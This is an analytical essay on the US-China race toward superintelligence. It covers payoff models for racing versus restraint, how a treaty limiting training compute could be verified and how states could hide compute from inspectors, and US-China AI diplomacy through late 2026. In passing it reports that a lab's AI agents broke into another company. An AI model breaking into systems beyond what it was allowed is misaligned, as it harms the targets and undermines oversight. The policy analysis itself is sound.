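The strongest reason to race is that the other side may do so anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that holding back would leave a 20% chance of China building superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing is then the safer choice, even though it puts everyone at risk.

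The example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also carried an independent 12% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk of racing would be about 21%, slightly more than the risk of holding back. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5% would make restraint the better choice even without the risk of war. The case for racing therefore depends largely on whether such an agreement could work.

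Whether to slow down also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that they should protect their large advantage in computing power. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make its concern unreasonable. A government with superintelligence might be able to monitor and manipulate its people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it.

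Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would also make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for safety research and then negotiate from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that this plan assumes China won't attack first and Washington will want to use its lead for safety. The second assumption looks doubtful, since the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about controlling superintelligence.

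Another argument for moving quickly is that researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them. *Against racing to AGI* presents this as one of the best arguments against its own position. It is a good reason not to stop too early, but researchers could use a pause to study the models they already have.

### How much trust would a deal need?

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt, in which each side is better off holding back as long as the other does too. Roussel and colleagues found that mutual pausing can be stable for similar reasons. The table compares Katzke and Futerman's payoffs with the prisoner's dilemma that *Against racing to AGI* uses to represent the racers' view.

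| Choices | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |

Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever *p* is.

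Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support a deal. But the 11% confidence threshold depends on their assumption that a lone racer gets a payoff of only 2, because superintelligence is so dangerous to the country that builds it. If a lone racer got 8 and two racers got 3 each, a state would need to be more than 60% confident that the other would hold back. Leaders who think they can control superintelligence will therefore demand much better inspections than leaders who fear it.

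### Why states resist inspection

Arms control agreements are rare, even though weapons are expensive and rivals would often gain by building fewer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government in a war. For example, an inspector checking that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model might learn that the centre runs the country's air defences.

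Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. They call this the *dead zone* for arms control and place AI in it. Nuclear power is easier to inspect because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. To check an advanced AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

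Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on all AI would probably fail, but think superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. States could also keep training sites separate from the computers that serve their armed forces. This makes a narrow treaty more plausible, though the line between superintelligence and other AI is less clear than they suggest. Today's leading models are commercial products, and a developer could move towards superintelligence by improving them. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

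A less ambitious deal might be easier to reach. War on the Rocks considers limited monitoring that would warn each side of the other's progress without requiring either to slow down. But even this monitoring would expose some secrets, and better AI tools for analysing the data would help inspectors infer things they weren't meant to learn.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI look different from civilian AI to try to move it out of the dead zone. A cartel of leading states and companies would set common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special hardware or produce explanations of their decisions that people can audit. Members would sell advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the standards, much as nuclear exporters require safeguards from their customers.

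States have created such a difference by policy before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Certified wood sells at a higher price, and the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also offer help that companies can't easily provide themselves, as customs agencies do in the scheme that keeps conflict diamonds off the market.

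The cartel could make ordinary military competition more predictable, but it wouldn't slow the development of AGI. Its marks identifying military systems would also be least useful against a member determined to cheat, who could leave them off a secret weapon. Inspectors would then have to search civilian systems for unmarked military ones, which is the problem the marks were meant to solve.

### Checking a limit on training runs

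A treaty could instead limit the computation used to train each new model, measured in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Enforcement would take four steps.

1. **Track new chips.** Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre. This is feasible because so few companies are involved: the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production.
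2. **Find existing chips.** Each country would declare what it has, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US–China deal of this kind, and *Introducing Plan A* reports its estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.
3. **Monitor declared data centres.** Inspectors would use cameras, power meters and devices that record the data passing between chips. They could also rerun small parts of a declared computation to see whether they got the same result.
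4. **Search for hidden data centres.** Governments would use satellites, electricity records, spies and whistleblowers.

The third step includes *compute accounting*, which compares what a data centre could have done with what its owner says it did. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. In 30 days, 50,000 of them perform about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. If the owner can account for only 4 × 10^25, the unexplained 1.2 × 10^25 is enough for a training run above a 10^25 ceiling. Measurement errors matter more when the ceiling is low. A 10% error here, about 5 × 10^24 operations, would be half of a 10^25 ceiling but five times a 10^24 one.

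*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A party that cheated would have to defeat all six. Rodriguez and Cox, in an account of the AI Futures Project's plan, put the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with spending on AI.

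### Hidden computers

Finding undeclared computers is the hardest step, and a lower ceiling makes it harder. The table shows roughly how long H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take to reach each ceiling.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
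| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, because sites that large need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. In that study, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

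Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They think around a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips may be unaccounted for. A single site with a million chips would be almost impossible to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so a million would need as much power as a large power station produces. But the same paper notes that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a military could use one to run 100,000 chips off the grid.

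A state could also hide its computers under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a site with 100,000 chips is technically possible but makes economic sense only for an owner that cares mainly about secrecy. Satellites would be most likely to reveal it during construction or maintenance, when ships and cable-laying crews are at work. Mines and caverns may be a greater worry because engineers can reach the hardware more easily.

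Another option is to scatter the chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines groups of chips hidden behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. With groups of 16, a 10^26 run would need about 130 hosts. If each host had an independent 2% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 93%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* also describes such a scheme as highly unlikely to stay secret. That is probably right for a company, but a state could use its own military bases as hosts and punish anyone who talked.

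### Better methods need fewer chips

Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem in the long run because it weakens every ceiling. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years. The 100 chips in that 12-metre container could then train it in about four months.

The parties could lower the limit on computing power every year, but they would then have to inspect ever smaller sites. They could also restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check such restrictions, including some for finding covert projects. These checks would be much more intrusive than counting chips, since a new method may exist only in a few researchers' notes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects that better algorithms will eventually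 let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on computing power is therefore a way to gain time.

A limit on training runs is inadequate if it covers only the first stage of training. Developers can make the resulting model much more capable with further training, and they can run thousands of copies of it to do AI research. Some proposals set a separate, lower limit for further training. Inspectors would also need to know how a data centre uses its trained models, which is information that states want to protect.

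### Which methods are ready in 2026

States could start inspecting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It isn't yet feasible to reach the highest level of assurance, which involves short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant checks for deception. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that nobody knows how well they would work against loyal, well-trained staff.

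The technical methods are less mature. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around them until researchers made substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. These records would provide raw evidence about declared computers, but the method does not look for undeclared ones. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026) uses readings from the chips themselves to detect training disguised as other work. If the data centre's owner is the suspected cheat, the method works only on hardware that stops the owner from faking the readings.

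Koopmanschap and Barten find the same imbalance in eight proposals for international agreements, which pay more attention to monitoring declared data centres than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Their own analysis doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after a violation.

Governments can start testing ways to check compliance before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial. Inspectors could, for example, direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer says they are. This would be useful practice, but a commercial buyer that wants more chips has a much stronger reason to cooperate than a rival government with a secret programme.

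### How much could a cheat gain?

Inspectors have to catch a violation before the cheating state gains an advantage that the other side can't recover from. Vaynman and Volpe write that an agreement can last only if any secret lead would be short and small, and if the first state to reach AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its rivals. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, assume that superintelligence would be decisive, and argue that this makes cooperation more attractive.

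Both can be right, because the danger of superintelligence and the reward for cheating rise together. A leader who thinks a secret project would probably escape control has little reason to start one, even if nobody would notice. But a leader who is confident of controlling it has a strong reason to start, and only quick detection would deter them.

How much a state gains by cheating depends on how fast its hidden project works and how long it stays hidden. Suppose the honest state stops completely while a cheat with few chips advances at a quarter of the normal pace. After a year, the cheat has gained three months. China's released models are now roughly six to nine months behind America's, so China would still be behind if it cheated. If the United States cheated, its lead would grow to between nine and twelve months. If AI doubled the speed of the hidden research, the cheat would gain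 six months instead of three.

Detection might come too late to stop a short run. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a site with 100,000 H100s, a one-month run to 10^26 FLOP has about a 90% chance of finishing undetected. A ten-month run to 10^27 FLOP has only about a 35% chance. Slow detection is tolerable if short runs produce nothing dangerous. This is another reason algorithmic progress matters, since it allows shorter runs to produce more capable models.

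*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives a way to estimate how long inspectors have. The longest training run worth starting lasts

*T* = 1 / (*g*H + *g*S + *g*I)

years, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. After that, a project that started later with better tools would overtake it. If the rates are 0.3, 1.0 and 0.7, *T* is six months. If a treaty froze research and the cheat's spending, only the 0.3 would remain and *T* would be more than three years. A successful treaty would thus give inspectors more time to find a hidden project, but it would also let a patient cheat profit from a slow one.

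The ceiling should therefore be well below the level at which AI becomes decisive. If a state that cheats secretly gains three months when that level is two years of normal progress away, the honest state has time to respond, but the same gain could give the cheating state a decisive lead if the level is only two months away. An agreement is easiest to keep while superintelligence is still some way off, but governments may feel the least need for one then.

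A country might also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. A million of them could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about a month. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up to the AI Futures Project's scenario, reports a related criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the computing power that builds up under such a deal "dry tinder". The United States has far more computing power than China, so China would have good reason to demand a limit on the number of chips as well as on their use. That limit would require the United States to give up part of its largest advantage.

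## What Washington and Beijing have said and done

For four years, under presidents of both parties, the United States has mostly tried to enlarge its advantage in computing power. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in the most important technologies was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department cut off sales of the best AI chips to China.

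The race models predict that a state with a comfortable lead will give up some of it to take precautions. Their predictions differ on what a follower will do. The conduct of the two governments since 2022 is a rough test of the predictions for both leader and follower.

### America's official race

As a precaution, the Biden administration issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not limit what developers could train.

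The boldest official call to race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member panel that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI its highest procurement priority. The commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme, just as the original Manhattan Project began with poor intelligence about Germany's.

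Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific research with AI. In his order, he compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its aim was scientific discovery, not AGI.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Most of its roughly 90 measures remove regulations, speed up data centre construction or help American companies sell AI abroad. A few are precautions, such as research on how to control AI systems and government tests of the most advanced models for security risks. The plan doesn't set AGI as a goal, and it is closer to Kahl and Mitre's idea of several races than to the commission's sprint.

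### China as a reason to refuse safety rules

American officials have used fear of China mostly to argue against limits on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

Vance was less certain three months later, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government would pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer is closer to the trust dilemma than to the prisoner's dilemma, since he didn't rule out pausing if he were sure that China had stopped.

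Appeals to competition with China don't always succeed. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, partly on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he too cited the race with America's adversaries as a reason.

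Officials have also used the competition to defend safeguards. When Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, Sullivan argued that clear rules would help agencies and armed forces adopt AI faster, because people hesitate to use a system they don't trust. Safeguards seem to get the most support in Washington when their supporters can present them as a way to win the competition.

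Trump took the opposite view in September 2026 and was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. These officials thought caution might lose them the lead, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having a lead makes it possible to be cautious.

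### Chip controls that tighten and loosen

Washington's chip controls have changed erratically rather than moving with estimates of the gap with China, which suggests that Washington has not set them according to how far ahead it felt.

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | US restricts the weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
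| December 2024 | US restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| April 2025 | US requires licences for Nvidia's H20, another weakened chip | Tighter |
| July 2025 | US agrees to let Nvidia sell the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | US restricts the renting of advanced chips in other countries | Tighter |

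Washington's July 2025 reversal on selling chips to China took three months, and the gap between American and Chinese AI did not change comparably in that time. Washington was then negotiating with Beijing over tariffs and over China's exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many weapons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave a strategic reason. He wanted to sell Chinese developers enough chips to make them depend on American technology, though not the best ones. The US government therefore had two competing theories of how to stay ahead, one based on denying China chips and the other on making China dependent on American ones.

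Under the earlier controls, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one abroad, for example in Malaysia. The rule of November 2026 closed that gap. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need additional licences.

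A scandal may partly explain the timing. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. But Congress had been complaining about remote access since at least 2025, and Tang notes that the House had passed a bill to restrict it.

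On the day the rule came out, Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also leading the AI talks with China, so his department was offering to share safety methods with Beijing while cutting off some of China's computing power.

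### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

The clearest sign of a race would be a Chinese counterpart to the American commission's programme, but no public document describes one. There is some evidence that Chinese leaders want AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind chatbots already use, so the Politburo may have meant something more modest.

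In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, proposed that China pursue AGI as it had once pursued "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced its nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. His proposal is evidence that an influential scientist wanted a national AGI programme and didn't think China had one yet.

Some Chinese companies state their aims much more plainly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

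China's national plans put more weight on using AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI chips and software and direct its efforts towards practical applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Kahl and Mitre think Americans neglect this race to adopt AI. The plan is consistent with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument, based on earlier industrial revolutions, that the countries that gained most power were those that spread new technologies widely, not necessarily those that invented them first.

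China's latest five-year plan is harder to interpret. It calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). That fits a race to AGI, but also the ambitious industrial policy China has had for decades.

China's chip purchases are better evidence of its views on AGI than its written statements. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate, would want every good chip it could get. Yet in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. AsiaOne reports that Bessent described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 in November 2026 and attributed this to China's effort to build its own supply.

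Chinese companies, however, have rented American chips in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect some of them of smuggling chips. The companies clearly want computing power, even if Beijing prefers that they get it from Chinese chips. That preference is evidence against a state-led sprint, but it would also make sense in a race that Beijing expected to last 15 years, since a country that depends on its rival for chips can lose them at any time.

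On balance, China seems to be in a long race for technological strength. Some of its companies are trying to build AGI, while the state seems mainly interested in what AI can do for the economy and the armed forces. A secret AGI programme is possible, but a large one would need a great many chips, and China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power for all its uses.

### How Beijing sees American intentions

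In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression" against China. Chip controls are the most obvious example. American officials say the controls protect national security, but from Beijing they can look like an attempt to keep China weak permanently. A country that believes this about its rival has little reason to expect generosity if the rival gets AGI first.

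In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the resulting deadlock. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears that slowing down would leave it further behind. Both fears are reasonable, and a government can have them without seeking world domination.

Lonergan points out that Beijing treats AI as a danger to the security of the regime and the Party as well as to international security. American leaders don't share the worry about regime security. An American model that was never put to military use could still look threatening to Beijing if millions of Chinese people could ask it about politics.

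Much less is known about how Beijing sees private laboratories. The summons to Nvidia suggests that officials there suspect American companies of acting for their government. They had some grounds, since members of Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location. The Chinese military researchers who treated AlphaGo as a display of American state power also linked a company's work to the state. But no public evidence shows whether Xi thinks Washington could make OpenAI or Anthropic stop a project, or whether he would believe an American president who said that it couldn't.

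### China's proposals for the rest of the world

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI must always remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries, a clear reference to American chip controls. In July 2025, three days after Trump published his action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies.

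China's proposals suit a country that is behind, because sharing technology would help it catch up. China can also count on wide support from developing countries at the United Nations. None of its proposals would put an enforceable limit on its own largest training runs. Beijing's concern about safety may still be sincere, but a state that cared only about catching up could make much the same proposals.

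China is also selective about international commitments on military AI. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on the responsible military use of AI, but China declined. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the final declaration.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

The first agreement between the two governments on military AI contained one commitment, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed it when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul document, which contained similar language.

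The promise restrains how states use AI but does not slow its development. It also does not rule out an AI system that reads the radar data, concludes that an attack is under way, recommends a response and gives a president four minutes to approve it. A human would still make the decision, but with very little control over it. Neither side can check what the other has automated, and neither gave up much, because no government is known to want a machine that launches missiles on its own.

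The agreement didn't change the rest of the relationship. About two weeks later, the United States restricted exports of memory chips to China, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use all three. The two governments held only one official dialogue on AI during Biden's presidency, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

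### The talks of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent called the countries the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" and said he wanted more transparency between them. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two men kept chip controls out of the discussion. That may have been necessary, given how the Geneva talks had gone, but it meant they did not address the largest dispute.

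China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the exchange was part of consultations on economic and trade issues. AI therefore reached the summit through a channel set up for tariff talks and led by two officials whose main job is the economy.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

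The American version is almost identical, except that it refers to "super intelligence" throughout, as shown by the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This is Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't mean that the two governments agreed to discuss systems far better than the best humans, although such systems could come up.

Publicly, Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The Chinese account of their meeting also mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

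The agreement does not limit training runs, set common safety standards or let either side inspect the other. As late as 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Lonergan's assessment

Lonergan assessed the agreement on 6 November, before the next round of talks. She would judge it as a set of *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, to reduce the risk that an accident or misunderstanding turns into a conflict. She argues that it isn't arms control, because it wouldn't restrain American or Chinese innovation or change the balance of AI power, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

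This is a fair standard, and the agreement has some value when judged by it. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre, a quick, detailed warning could stop Beijing from retaliating for an attack that nobody intended.

But a government that had deliberately sabotaged a Chinese laboratory would also send a warning blaming a runaway agent. Beijing would have reason to believe the warning only if it came with evidence, such as the agent's logs, or arrived before China had noticed the break-in. Reliable warnings about small incidents would make a later warning about a large one easier to believe, so there is good reason to start sending them now.

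Both sides also have reasons to stay silent. Zhang and Du note that disclosing a failure helps everyone but hurts whoever discloses it, and may expose weaknesses to attackers. A company might hesitate to tell its own government, let alone a rival one.

Crisis calls help only if someone answers them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to withhold such contacts when relations are bad, which is when they would be most useful.

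### What Shenzhen added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times also reports that he warned against having illusions about the differences between them. If the exchange happens, it would be the most substantial part of the dialogue, because it could make both countries' models safer without revealing how either side builds them.

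Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, along with unresolved disputes over chips. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he meant only minimum guardrails and said they hadn't discussed what the minimum would be.

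The same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) treats these as different approaches to governing AI. They are at least partly compatible, since Trump seems willing to accept an understanding with one powerful rival but not rules made by everyone else.

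Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

| Agreement | What the two sides accepted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning systems, AI advice, other weapons, any checks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Chips, limits on development, what counts as an incident, who answers |
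| Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Humans take part in decisions on major military action | What "major" and "involved" mean, cyberattacks, any checks |

The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it may require less. The Lima statement required human control, whereas the Shenzhen understanding requires only that a person be "involved", which arguably includes someone who presses a button when a machine recommends it. Cyberattacks are the most important case, because they are the most likely form of AI sabotage and it isn't clear that they would count as major military action. The evidence for the understanding is one participant's oral account.

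The presidents of the United States, China and Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. The Korea Times notes that the declaration did not mention arms reduction talks, which China has long rejected because its arsenal is smaller than the other two countries'. Beijing might object for a similar reason to a proposal to freeze AI computing power at present levels, which would leave the United States with seven times as much as China.

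As of the end of November, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the mid-December G20 summit in Miami. It isn't clear whether officials had already held a separate session of the AI dialogue, or whether the incident channel was working.

### Did the summer of 2026 change Washington's mind?

Washington's tone on AI safety changed in 2026. Vance had played down safety in Paris, but 19 months later the same administration was proposing an alert system to China. China's tone changed little, as Xi had already called for human control of AI in 2023.

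Two events in July 2026 could have caused this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies sent their letter to the US government. By 14 September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that well-known people in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation for weeks before the agreement.

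The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Both governments wanted to protect a trade truce and needed something to announce. Officials also had reason to worry before July, because Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April over the model's hacking ability. Contacts on AI may also have begun earlier, since Ng lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits.

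Most likely, trade diplomacy provided the occasion for the agreement and the incidents influenced what the officials discussed. Trade can explain why the leaders met so often and why a treasury secretary was in charge, but not why they chose this subject. The agreement's channel for reporting serious incidents involving a country's own models is something a government might want after the Hugging Face break-in. The employees asked for a way to control the pace of automated AI research, which the agreement does not include, though the appeals may have drawn attention to AI.

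This theory is inferred from public events, and a single document could disprove it. A Treasury draft of the alert system from the spring, for example, would show that the July break-in at most sped up the work. Trump's statements give the theory little support, since he kept dismissing the danger while his officials negotiated about it.

### What each side did with its position

If fear of a rival's lead makes states careless, they should have dropped the most limits when the gap was smallest. The next table compares periods.

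| Government and period | Perceived position | Safety limits at home | Conduct towards the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2022–24 | Ahead | Added reporting on the largest training runs | Tightened chip controls, held talks |
| Washington, 2025 | Ahead, but less securely | Removed the reporting rule, opposed state laws | Tightened chip controls, then loosened them |
| Washington, autumn 2026 | Ahead and determined to stay there | Resisted new guardrails | Tightened chip controls, offered an alert channel |
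| Beijing, 2023–26 | Behind, especially in chips | Softened its draft rules for chatbots | Restricted mineral exports, proposed global bodies, accepted talks |

The second row appears to fit the theory, since Washington removed limits in the year that DeepSeek's R1 shook its confidence, but the change of president explains the decision better than the change in the gap. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, and his party had already promised to do so in its 2024 platform. Fear of China may have made the later attacks on state laws easier to justify, but the administration disliked such laws anyway.

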